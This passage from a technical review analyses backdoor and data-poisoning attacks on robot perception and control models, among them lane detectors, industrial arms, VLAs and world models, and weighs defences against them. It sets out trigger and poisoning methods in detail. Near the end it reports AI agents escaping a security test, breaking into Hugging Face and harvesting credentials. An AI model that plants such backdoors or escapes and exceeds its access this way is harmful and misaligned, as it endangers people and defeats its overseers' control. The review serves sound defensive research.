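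Changes to training could also weaken the trigger. Zhao and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 cm to the recorded height of the hand. The policy then succeeded in 24 of 30 trials at a table height of 72 cm, where it had always failed before, and its success rate at the original height did not fall. Noise larger than the attacker's shift would make the trigger harder to distinguish from the normal pose. Removing the joint readings from the input would stop the policy from using them to detect the trigger, though camera images could still reveal the pose. Zhao and colleagues studied only ordinary generalisation and did not test either measure against this backdoor.

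More varied starting poses would make a hidden trigger much easier to notice, because a single pose that makes the policy fail stands out when the policy works from almost everywhere else. When Jung and Park replaced their two starting poses with eight, average success over six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% for one policy and from 14.2% to 72.5% for another. Adding two more poses near a weak one raised success there from 30% to 75%.

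Further training on clean demonstrations may also remove some of the backdoor. Guo and colleagues found that their watermark survived a little fine-tuning but faded as training continued. A customer with a small set of trusted recordings could therefore use further training as an easy precaution, though an owner would see the fading as a weakness of the watermark.

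## Poisoned camera data in perception systems and robot demonstrations

The joint-angle backdoor works only if someone moves the arm into the trigger pose, but a backdoor in camera data can respond to an object the attacker leaves on the road or the workbench. To create this backdoor, the attacker adds the object to some of the training images and changes the target outputs for those images, which are lane positions for a perception module and motor commands for a policy.

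### Traffic cones and lane markings

A lane detector is a perception module that turns a camera image into points along the lane boundaries. It learns from images in which people have marked these boundaries. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) built what they describe as the first backdoor for such a system. They added two traffic cones in an unusual arrangement to between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public highway dataset (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew a lane boundary in those images so that it led in the wrong direction. Developers often buy annotations from outside companies, so a dishonest supplier could do this without access to the training process.

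Han and colleagues trained four types of detector and measured the angle in the image between the true course and the predicted one. Without the cones, the poisoned detectors were off by less than 3°, about the same as clean ones. With the cones in view, 20 poisoned images were enough to throw the predicted course off by 16° to 25°, while clean detectors stayed within about 3°. Using 100 poisoned images instead of 20 added at most 5° to the error.

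The marked lane in these images is visibly wrong. A second version of the attack hides the error by exploiting the step that shrinks images before training. If a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel in 16, an attacker can control what the small image shows by changing only those pixels in the large one. The detectors used smoother methods that blend neighbouring pixels, but Han and colleagues could still calculate suitable changes. The full-size image showed a right-hand bend with a correct annotation, and the small image showed a left-hand bend with the cones. This version turned the predicted course by 21° to 35°.

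The attacker has to know or guess the method used to shrink the images, though only a few are common. Han and colleagues argue that reviewers normally look at the original images, because the training program does the shrinking. A team can defeat the attack by saving some of the shrunken images and checking the annotations against those.

### From a false lane to the steering

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, shifted every lane point sideways by 60 pixels, in images 1,280 pixels wide. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which is an assumed value, this is the same as turning the camera by 3.4°. At a distance of 20 m, the lane appears

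20 × 60/1,000 = 1.2 m

too far to one side. A car that steers towards the middle of the lane 20 m ahead will settle 1.2 m from the true middle, because only there does the false lane lie straight ahead. The joint that stops at 85° because its encoder reads 5° too high fails in the same way. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.85 m of space on each side, so it would end up 35 cm over the marking.

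The car needs time to move that far. At 100 km/h, it passes a cone less than two seconds after first seeing it 50 m away, whereas dirt on the lens stays in view. The sudden onset also helps the defender, because a real lane doesn't jump sideways by 1.2 m between two frames. Software that compares each detected lane with the previous one could reject the change.

Han and colleagues tested their backdoor on two real vehicles. In one test, a small unmanned vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one and drove into the trees beside the road. They present these tests as examples and don't give a success rate.

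### Light, viewpoint and mud

The cone trigger was fragile. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack with 10% of the images poisoned, then altered the test images to imitate other viewpoints and weather. They compared the cones with their own trigger, a patch of mud with no fixed shape. The table shows the attack success rate for one detector, LaneATT, measured as the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position.

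| Test condition | Cone trigger | Mud trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 94% |
| Trigger in another position | 55% | 87% |
| Different shape | 85% | 94% |
| Different viewpoint | 64% | 94% |
| Different size | 93% | 93% |
| Sunlight | 51% | 92% |
| Shadow | 52% | 94% |
| Rain | 79% | 94% |
| Snow | 60% | 92% |

A score of about 53% seems to mean that the attack had no effect. Another detector scored 53% under every condition after an attack that had evidently failed. A failed attack probably still scores this high because the score also counts image rows where neither the true nor the false lane has a point. Sunlight and shadow therefore seem to have disabled the cone trigger completely.

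The mud trigger holds up better because Zhang, Liu and colleagues randomly varied its outline and position in the training images, so the detector learned to respond to a certain amount of brown. They also trained with simulated weather, without which the average score under changed light and weather fell from 93% to 83%. Poisoning 1% of the images gave an average score of 74%, 5% gave 92%, and higher rates barely raised it further.

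The researchers then had a small robot car follow a model road at 1 km/h, with 20 trials per setting. The car left its lane in 90% to 95% of trials with mud stickers on the road, in 75% to 85% with dirt on the lens, and in 5% to 10% on a clean road. They don't report how an unpoisoned detector performed with the same dirt. That comparison would be useful because they chose mud partly because of earlier research showing that dirty roads can mislead ordinary lane detectors. Such a general trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, since ordinary mud could set off the attack during a test drive.

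*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that used an image generator to add natural-looking mud or cones to 10% of the training images, placing each one where the detector was most sensitive. The researchers also found that busy city scenes weaken these attacks. Averaged over different attack goals, the older mud trigger scored 90% against the LaneATT detector on highway images but 55% on city images, where the new method scored 76%.

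For the sideways shift alone, the new attack scored 74% on the city dataset and 57% on 100 photographs of real cones, taken by day and night. When Liao and colleagues added rain, blur or objects that partly hid the view, the score fell to between 45% and 49%, which they call a slight drop. However, a crude attack with a white square scored 47% on the same dataset with the same detector and aim, so the trigger may have stopped working. A score for an unpoisoned detector would show whether it had.

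Repairing a poisoned detector is difficult. Fifty more rounds of training on clean data lowered the attack's score only from 74% to 64%. Removing neurons lowered it to 16%, but by then accuracy on clean images had fallen from 74% to 21%. A vision-language model that checked the poisoned images for anything odd flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Having someone else re-annotate a sample of the images would probably be more effective, because the marked lane is 60 pixels from where it should be even when the cone looks natural.

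Other perception modules are vulnerable too. *6DAttack* (2025) extends backdoors to networks that estimate an object's position and orientation, which a robot arm may need to grasp it. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video. The attacker inserts an oncoming rider into the first four frames of a training clip but leaves the next four, which the network is trained to predict, as the camera recorded them. The network therefore learns to predict that such a rider will vanish.

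### Workshop objects and industrial arms

To poison a policy trained on images, the attacker changes the recorded commands instead of an annotation. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. One task was to sort grey and black screws into two containers, and the other was to collect parts from a table and place them on a tray by colour. The triggers were everyday workshop objects at the edge of the overhead camera's view, away from the parts the robot handled.

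Zhang, Zeng and colleagues altered five of the 50 training episodes for an ACT policy, a poison rate of 10%. In each, they added the trigger and changed only one segment of the movement, so the share of altered commands was well below 10%. The arm was meant to drop a black screw or a roll of solder wire while lifting it when the trigger was in view.

| Arm and task | Success rate without the trigger | Attack success rate |
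|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting screws | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, collecting parts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm 6, sorting screws | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6, collecting parts | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A result of 9 successes in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56% and nearly 100%. Over all four combinations, the attack succeeded in 36 of 40 trials, which narrows the range to between 76% and 97%. The study reports no figures for an unpoisoned policy, which might also drop a screw occasionally but is unlikely to do so in nine out of ten trials.

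The text describes the attack as moving objects to the wrong place, but the pictures show the arm dropping them. Dropping an object is easier to teach because the gripper only has to open once.

A factory's usual safety functions would not stop either fault. They check limits on position, speed and force, and an arm that drops a screw doesn't exceed any of them.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues propose a filter that cleans the camera image before the policy receives it. From clean demonstrations, it learns which parts of the image belong to the task. It then looks for places outside those parts to which the policy pays unusual attention, and paints over them. They compared the filter with further training on clean data, using the sorting task with the trigger in view:

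| Defence | Attack succeeded | Robot completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, smallest amount | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Further training, medium amount | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Further training, largest amount | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Image filter | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The last row adds up to six outcomes in five trials, so either the two figures come from different runs or the robot recovered after dropping a screw. The filter slowed production little, if at all. On a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with the filter and 31 without it. On a small on-board computer, it completed 29 with the filter and 32 without it.

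The filter cannot find a trigger on the workpiece or the arm, because it leaves those parts of the image unchanged. In a fixed factory cell, an engineer could get much of the same protection by blacking out everything outside the work area in training and in use. With only 50 demonstrations, someone could also watch them all, and would see the arm drop a part in five of them.

### Forcing a complete movement

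Making a robot fail is easier than making it do a particular thing. If a movement has five stages and the robot completes each one in 90% of attempts, it completes all five in only

0.9⁵ = 59%

of attempts. An attacker who wants any failure needs just one stage to go wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, compared backdoors with different aims on three VLAs in the LIBERO simulator, poisoning 4% of the demonstrations each time. Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, replaces the whole recorded movement with another one, such as picking up a different object. Its trigger combines an object in view with a code word in the instruction.

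| Aim of the attack | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π₀-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure (BadVLA, object as trigger) | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Open gripper (TabVLA, mark in the image and word) | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| A specific complete movement (BackdoorVLA) | 75% | 52% | 48% |

The average for the complete movement was 58.4%. It was 82% in the group of tasks with different objects but 28% in the long tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the variety of the long tasks and the few demonstrations of each.

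*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later examined at which stage such attacks fail when only 1% of the demonstrations are poisoned. The robot nearly always approached the object the attacker had chosen. With GoBA, another attack of this type, the share of runs still following the attacker's plan fell by 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. With BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45 points between releasing the object and placing it stably.

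In the tests by Li and colleagues, the code word alone had a higher success rate (67%) than the object alone (46%) or both together (58%). Changing light can't explain this, since the simulator's lighting is stable. (The next section covers a trigger-word attack on SmolVLA.) Raising the poison rate from 2% to 10% increased the average attack success rate on OpenVLA from 61% to 76%, but some individual results were erratic. For π₀-fast in one group of tasks, the attack success rate was 44% with 2% poison, 82% with 4% and 41% with 10%, so chance differences between training runs may matter as much as the poison rate.

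None of the defences tested stopped the attack while leaving the robot usable. Adding noise to the camera images had no effect on the attack. A language model that screened the instructions lowered the average attack success rate on OpenVLA from 75% to 55%. A fixed sentence telling the robot to perform only normal tasks reduced the success rate to zero, but the robot then completed no normal tasks.

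### One per cent poison and control of the training

Huang and colleagues reached a much higher attack success rate with less poison. For OpenVLA-OFT, they replaced 5 of 500 demonstrations with poisoned ones. When the trigger object appeared, the robot ignored its instruction, picked up the object and placed it on a plate in 86.4% of trials. Without the trigger, it completed its normal task in 95.2% of trials, compared with a published rate of 97.6% for a clean model.

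The 1% figure is misleading on its own because the attacker also controls the training. Huang and colleagues first adjusted the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position until the model, whose weights they could read, responded to it as strongly as possible. In ordinary training, clean and poisoned demonstrations update the same weights, and with 99 clean ones for each poisoned one, the clean ones largely undo the effect of the poisoned ones. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues gave the model two small sets of additional weights and trained one only on clean demonstrations and the other only on poisoned ones. After training, they merged both sets into the model, leaving no separate part for a defender to remove.

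| Trigger object | Training | Success rate without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GoBA) | Ordinary | 86.2% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary (BackdoorVLA) | Ordinary | 91.6% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary | Modified | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Adjusted to the model | Ordinary | 89.2% | 68.8% |
| Adjusted to the model | Modified | 95.2% | 86.4% |

All five rows use the same poison rate. The first two rows apply to an attacker who can only edit a dataset and knows nothing about the model. The comparison slightly favours the new method because it started from a model that had already learned the tasks, while the two older attacks started from the general OpenVLA weights.

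The fourth row is more worrying for people who share datasets. Adjusting the trigger requires the model's weights, which are public for many VLAs, so an attacker might do this without controlling the victim's training. Here the attacker adjusted the trigger to the same model that later learned from the poisoned data. Huang and colleagues don't test whether the trigger would work on a model that someone else had trained differently.

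An attacker who controls the training has little need for a low poison rate to avoid detection, since nobody else has to see the data, but a low rate keeps the model working well on its normal tasks. Such an attack would realistically reach customers through a finished model they download, so inspecting datasets offers no protection. Further training by the customer helps only a little. After 5,000 steps on clean demonstrations, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time, and success on normal tasks had fallen to 90%. The attack success rate was still 75% when the images were compressed and 73% when they were blurred.

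### Small offsets that add up

All these attacks put a visible mistake into the demonstrations. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, tried to make the mistake too small to notice. Their attack exploits two common design choices. Many VLAs give commands as relative movements ("2 mm to the left") rather than positions, and the robot carries them out in blocks, without new images in between. If the attacker adds an offset δ to each relative command, the error after a block of K steps is

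δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

An offset of 0.5 mm per step becomes 25 mm after 50 steps, enough for a gripper to miss a small object. If the commands were absolute positions, the same offset would leave the gripper only 0.5 mm from its target. Averaging overlapping blocks, a common way to smooth a robot's motion, doesn't cancel the offsets because they all point the same way.

New images limit the error but don't remove it. Suppose the policy gets a new image after every step and corrects a tenth of the visible error, while the trigger adds 0.5 mm per step. The error then levels off at 0.5/0.1 = 5 mm, where each correction equals the error added. In the experiments, using a new image after every step lowered the attack success rate to 56%. Xu and colleagues consider updating this often too slow for practical use and suggest shortening the blocks only when the gripper is close to an object.

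The attack poisoned one episode per task, about 2% of episodes, and altered only the part where the arm approaches the object. The trigger was a small coloured patch added to the camera image. All tests took place in LIBERO.

| Model | Success rate, clean data | Success rate, poisoned data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π₀ | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

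The attack success rate here is the share of normal performance lost when the trigger is present, so it counts any failure. With the trigger, the robot still completed about 6% to 7% of its tasks. When Xu and colleagues halved the poison rate to 1%, some tasks had no poisoned episode and the attack became much weaker. An attack can therefore require at least one poisoned example of each task, which a low average poison rate does not show.

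Xu and colleagues give weak support for their claim that the poison is undetectable. They show that the video frames and training curves look normal, and they increase each offset gradually to avoid a sudden jerk that could reveal the attack. They list the attack as passing human review and motion sensors but give no detection rates for either. They also state a drift magnitude of 0.3 m, although the drift begins only 0.15 m from the object. If 0.3 m is the total deviation, the robot misses by far more than the few centimetres in their explanation.

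The altered commands are also not completely smooth. The formula makes the added offset largest at the end of the altered stretch. Unless the recording ends there too, the next command jumps back to its unaltered value, and a filter for sudden changes could detect the jump.

Comparing commands with the measured motion would expose the reversed commands of the joint-angle backdoor, and it works here too. Each offset is so small that an engineer has to add up the relative commands over, say, 50 steps and compare the total with the change in the gripper's position. On a clean recording the two should roughly agree, apart from the arm's normal lag. In the example above, they would differ by 25 mm. Replaying the recorded commands in a simulator would also reveal the fault, because the gripper would miss the object.

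### Camera triggers on real arms

Two of these studies tested the same kind of attack in simulation and on a real arm, though with different tasks.

| Attack and model | Attack success rate, simulation | Attack success rate, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Open gripper (TabVLA), π₀-fast | 93% to 95% | 20% |
| Complete movement (BackdoorVLA), π₀-fast | 48% | 50% |
| Complete movement (Huang and colleagues), π₀.₅ | 80% | 57.5% |

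The BackdoorVLA result doesn't fit a general rule that camera triggers work less well in the real world than in simulation. Li and colleagues describe their real-world results as lower than those in simulation. They are lower than the simulation average for three models, but not lower than the simulation result for π₀-fast, the model they used on the real arm.

Huang and colleagues trained a model on 200 clean and 2 poisoned demonstrations per task, then tested it on a small six-joint arm in 80 trials with the trigger present. The robot completed the attacker's movement in 46 trials and failed at its own task in 72. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 62.5% for an unpoisoned version. The same model had succeeded in over 90% of trials in simulation, with or without poison, so its generally weaker handling of real objects probably explains much of the attack's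 decline from simulation to the real arm.

None of these figures measures transfer from simulation, because both teams recorded the poisoned demonstrations on the real arm with the real trigger. Li and colleagues came closest to testing it, with a printed pattern designed in simulation to mislead an unpoisoned model. The real robot failed in 42.5% of trials with the pattern, but their backdoored model failed in 40% without any trigger, so the pattern may have had almost no effect. In camera tests by Lu and colleagues, however, run-time interference from lasers and ultrasound disrupted a real arm more than a simulated one. Such interference only has to destroy the image, which takes less precision than making a network recognise one particular object.

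Neither team systematically varied the light or the camera position on the real arm, so the best evidence on those factors still comes from lane detection. That evidence suggests that a common training practice may help the attacker. Developers often randomly change the brightness and colours of training images to make a policy more robust. The same changes are applied to the poisoned images, which may teach the network to recognise the trigger in any light, much as simulated weather helped the lane-detection network recognise the mud.

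## Poison from shared datasets and synthetic data

A trigger can also be a word in the robot's instruction. A word doesn't change with the light or the viewpoint, and an attacker can add one to a recording by editing a line of text. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested how few such recordings a malicious contributor would have to add to a dataset to disable a real arm.

### One poisoned episode, then three

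Bühler and Schutera ran SmolVLA on an SO-101 arm, with one camera above the table and one on the wrist. The arm had to pick up a Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square within 30 seconds. An experienced operator recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each. Bühler and Schutera used 320 for training and kept 80 for measuring errors.

Each poisoned episode was made from a clean one by repeating its first frame for the whole episode, putting the trigger word in front of the instruction, and replacing every command with the same fixed pose. This requires no robot and no new recording.

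SmolVLA first learned the task from the clean episodes over 100,000 training steps. Three copies then trained for another 40,000 steps, each on the 320 clean episodes plus either zero, one or three poisoned ones. This order may favour the attack, because no clean training followed that could have weakened it.

Each model ran 120 trials, 30 with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word at the front, in the middle or at the end of the instruction.

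| Poisoned episodes added | Share of episodes | Success rate without the word | Success rate with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | about 50% | 0% |

Even without poisoning, the word cuts the model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%, perhaps because the model performs poorly on unfamiliar phrasing. One poisoned episode therefore accounts for the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, not the drop from 50% that Bühler and Schutera also cite. If any failure counts as a success for the attacker, the attack success rate is 72% with no poison, 93% with one poisoned episode and 100% with three.

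A drop from 25 successes in 90 trials to 6 is too large to attribute to chance in the trials. But each poison level had only one training run, and two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different policies.

It would also help to know how the poisoned models react to another strange word, because part of the drop from 27.8% to 6.7% could come from the models becoming more sensitive to odd instructions in general. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) included such a control for language models by testing phrases that resembled the trigger.

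### Imprecise motion and a locked pose

The model with three poisoned episodes in its training data moved the arm to the fixed pose and did nothing else. The model with one still moved the arm roughly as it should, but no longer precisely enough to finish the task.

Bühler and Schutera also compared the predicted joint angles with the recorded ones in the 80 held-out episodes and rescaled the error so that 1 stands for the most accurate result in the study and 0 for the least accurate. With the trigger word, the model with one poisoned episode scored 0.94, the same as without the word, while the model with three scored 0.17.

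The scale is too coarse to show small errors clearly because the locked pose sets its lower end. Suppose a joint should be at 50°, the attacker's pose has it at 10°, and the half-trained backdoor gives that pose a weight of 2%. The joint is then off by 0.8°, which moves a gripper 40 cm away by about 6 mm. That could be enough to miss a Lego brick. Bühler and Schutera don't analyse the failures in this way, so partial learning of the pose is only one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked the model only against recorded commands would have seen nothing wrong, even with the trigger word in the instruction.

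The trigger word always came first in training, but it also worked in other positions. With three poisoned episodes, all 90 trials failed wherever the word stood. The pull towards the fixed pose weakened as the word moved back in the sentence, with the accuracy score rising from 0.05 at the front to 0.18 in the middle and 0.27 at the end.

These poisoned episodes would be easy to find because the video is frozen for 15 seconds, the command never changes, and the recorded joint angles never follow it. A list of the dataset's instructions would also show the strange word. Bühler and Schutera leave detection to future work. An attacker with a robot could avoid the frozen video by recording the arm actually moving to the pose, but the strange word would still be in the instruction.

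During operation, software that accepts only instructions from a fixed list would block this trigger, but not a trigger that is an ordinary word already on the list.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Three episodes are 0.9% of this small dataset. Bühler and Schutera apply that share, rounded to 1%, to the LeRobot community dataset, which contains 481 datasets with about 22,900 episodes, and get about 230 poisoned episodes. If the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned episodes rather than their share, three might still be enough.

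Experiments with language models support the idea that a poisoning attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, however large the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

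The figure of 250 does not hold for every attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs that planted a hidden tool call in a language model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a harder attack. They poisoned a model's first training stage so that it would run a malicious command on the user's computer even after several later stages of clean training. The attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With a rare string as the trigger, the success rate was 20% when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, but only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed. Each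 figure comes from a single training run. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, so the result can't show which mattered.

The type of trigger made a bigger difference. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack success rate averaged 10.5% over three runs when the trigger was a rare string and 92.7% when it was a common type of file path.

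A small calculation shows why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor. Suppose that a policy has already learned its task and adds a correction v to its command whenever the trigger word appears. N poisoned samples all demand a correction of d, and training penalises large corrections with a weight λ. The policy then minimises

N(d − v)² + λv²

which gives

v = d·N/(N + λ)

Clean samples don't contain the word, so even ten times as many of them would not change v. General damage does depend on the clean samples, because they cover the same situations as the false ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text of language models without planting a trigger. The models' error in predicting clean text rose roughly as a power of ε. Likewise, one-sided errors in a fixed share of the recorded commands shift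 the mean by the same amount regardless of the dataset's size.

But the formula for v depends on how the program adds up the errors. If it averages them over all M samples, as is common, the first term becomes (N/M)(d − v)². The result is then

v = d·p/(p + λ)

where p = N/M is the poison rate, so the share matters after all.

The length of training raises the same problem. Souly and colleagues' models read each poisoned document once, and training took longer when there was more clean text. Robot developers often fix the number of training steps and go through a small dataset many times, so adding clean data reduces how often the model sees each poisoned episode. For example, with 40,000 steps and 64 samples per step, three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones supply about 23,800 of the training samples. Among 22,900 clean episodes of the same length, they supply about 335. Increasing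 the number of poisoned episodes to 230 would raise that to about 25,500.

The projection of 230 is therefore reasonable if a developer keeps the number of training steps fixed. Far fewer might be enough if the developer trains longer on more data. Nobody has tested this on a robot. Bühler and Schutera used 320 clean episodes for every model, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned episodes from the effect of their share of the dataset either. An experiment could separate the two by adding 3 or 30 poisoned episodes to 3,200 clean ones and training on each mixture once for 40,000 steps and once for 400,000.

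The variety of the community data adds to the uncertainty. In the smolVLA study, the poisoned and clean episodes showed the same arm, table and task. If each of the 481 community datasets covers its own task, 230 poisoned episodes would leave more than half of the tasks without one. Xu and colleagues' small-offset attack became much weaker when some tasks had no poisoned episode. However, a trigger word that always leads to the same pose may transfer between tasks more easily.

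A user would also normally train a downloaded model further on their own robot. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Bühler and Schutera did not test the effect of further training, and they tried only one trigger word, one model and one type of arm.

The behaviour the attacker wants probably matters as much as the size of the dataset. One fixed pose, whatever the camera shows, is about the simplest thing a policy can learn. Guo and colleagues poisoned ten of 100 episodes to make the robot reverse its commands, which it can do only if it has also learned the correct ones. Huang and colleagues used only 1% poison and got a real arm to complete a full movement in more than half of the trials, but they also controlled the training.

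### Harmful training data from safe recordings

A dataset that is harmless when used directly for training can also produce poisoned synthetic data. A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next in a scene. Developers use it as a learned simulator to turn a few real recordings into many artificial ones. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who sells recordings of a robot doing its job safely. A policy trained directly on these recordings would work well. But the supplier has slightly changed the colours of some video frames, and the changes cause harm when the customer feeds those frames to a world model.

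The first type of world model they attacked takes an image and a written instruction and generates a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, then estimates which commands would produce the movement in the video. The video and commands together form a new demonstration.

To attack such a model, the supplier needs a copy of it, which is realistic because the best ones are expensive to train and some are public. The supplier first records how the model responds internally to a dangerous instruction, such as putting a metal fork on a plate for the microwave, then adjusts the colours of the image until a safe instruction produces almost the same response. When the customer asks for a harmless movement, the model generates a video of the dangerous one.

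Rathbun and colleagues tried this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public model they trained further on LIBERO. They used nine dangerous objects in three simulated scenes, generated 20 videos per object and setting, and judged every video by eye. The table gives averages over the nine objects.

| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from the model's training data | 42% | 26% |
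| Same as in the model's training data | 15% | 4% |

With unaltered images, about 1% of the videos showed the dangerous movement. The attack's success rate varied widely between scenarios. From the unfamiliar camera position and with a vague instruction, the attack worked in every video with a gun that did not belong in a gift box, but in only 5% of the videos with a bottle of oil that did not belong on a stove.

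A developer can write specific instructions, but the supplier chooses the objects and the camera position. Even with specific instructions, the unfamiliar camera position raised the average from 4% to 26%.

The count may somewhat overstate the attack's success. In many of the successful videos, the dangerous object turned into the requested one. For example, a cheese grater became a steak just before the gripper reached it. Rathbun and colleagues count this as a success because the same movement would pick up the grater in the real scene. But the video shows a steak at the moment of the grasp, so it is unclear what a policy trained on it would learn. Rathbun and colleagues also allowed fairly large colour changes and expect later attacks to need smaller ones.

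They did not get as far as poisoning a VLA. The generated videos contained impossible grasps and objects that appeared from nowhere, and the inverse dynamics model failed on the new scenes. Many unsuccessful attacks also spoiled the video, which would waste the customer's money or weaken the policy without teaching it anything dangerous.

### A simulator that punishes every action but one

The other type of world model predicts the next state from the current one and the robot's action. A policy can be trained in it by trial and error, as in an ordinary simulator. Here the attacker alters some of the starting images, which also contain a trigger object. The predictions then stay normal only if the policy takes the attacker's chosen action. After any other action they break down and the policy can't reach its goal, so it learns to take the chosen action whenever the trigger is present.

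Rathbun and colleagues demonstrated this attack end to end in a simple navigation task. They altered 5% of the starting states in a world model called DINO-WM, trained policies with five random seeds, and tested them in the task's ordinary simulator. The poisoned policies did as well as clean ones until the trigger was present, when they chose the attacker's action much more often and ran into a corner.

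The same method failed against another world model, r2Dreamer, which produced a believable sequence even from an image of pure noise. The attack worked only after Rathbun and colleagues also targeted the part of the model that estimates future reward, and they altered 25% of the data. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a point, the average distance between the policy's action and the one the attacker wanted fell from 1.41 to 0.51 when the trigger was present, and normal performance did not suffer.

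None of these tests involved a physical robot. The tests of a larger world model, trained on real recordings, measured only prediction quality. As intended, the predictions came closer to the clean ones as the robot's action approached the attacker's, but nobody trained a policy on them.

The defences performed badly. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos, which seems to be meant for other problems, missed the altered images and didn't even block a direct request to pick up a handgun. Rathbun and colleagues also asked a vision-language model to label 90 videos in which the robot picked up a dangerous object. It labelled 60 correctly, but only one of the ten with a fork. They suggest training world models on altered images, which may make the predictions less accurate, and building a filter that compares each video with its instruction. The filter could also check for objects that change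 into something else, which happened in many of the successful attacks.

An attacker can also poison the world model. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that a developer regularly retrains a world model on a robot's own log and that an attacker has access to the logger. The attacker first computes a plausible but false world model that leads the robot's planner to bad decisions. They then change a limited share of the recorded next states so that ordinary training moves the real model towards the false one.

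The changes stay close to the errors that a clean model makes. In simulated control tasks, the attack greatly reduced performance and got past several detectors, including one that adds up small deviations over time. One version alters both copies of a state, recorded as the result of one step and the start of the next. This defeats a check that compares the two copies, which would expose some attacks on controller tuning. The detectors did not adapt to the attack, so better ones may exist. The main experiments gave the attacker full knowledge of the world model.

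### Provenance, signing and review

All this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers poisoned their own data. A real attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, the platform where users download SmolVLA's base model, started with a malicious dataset. The attackers used the dataset to break into a computer system, not to teach a robot something false.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents used the dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and run code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later said in a technical report that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a security test while trying to solve it.

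Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that such findings have limits, since the absence of an unauthorised software release doesn't prove that the attacker had no write access. With write access to a platform, a poisoner could alter the recordings of many honest contributors at once.

The company closed the two weaknesses and tightened access to its clusters. These measures protect its servers, but they don't check whether a joint angle in an uploaded recording is correct. Bühler and Schutera say open-source robotics relies on community data with no guarantee that contributors are honest, and they call for dataset audits.

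A team can detect later tampering by recording a hash of the dataset after checking it, then comparing the hash before every training run. This matters most for datasets that consist of links to files elsewhere, because the files can change after publication. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack of this kind that could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images, for about $60. Datasets in the LeRobot format contain the recordings themselves, but a user who always downloads the latest version takes a similar risk.

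A digital signature adds proof of who published the file. It would stop an intruder without the publisher's key from passing off altered recordings as the publisher's. It would not stop the contributor in the smolVLA study, who could sign three poisoned episodes with their own key. The supplier of altered images for a world model could do the same.

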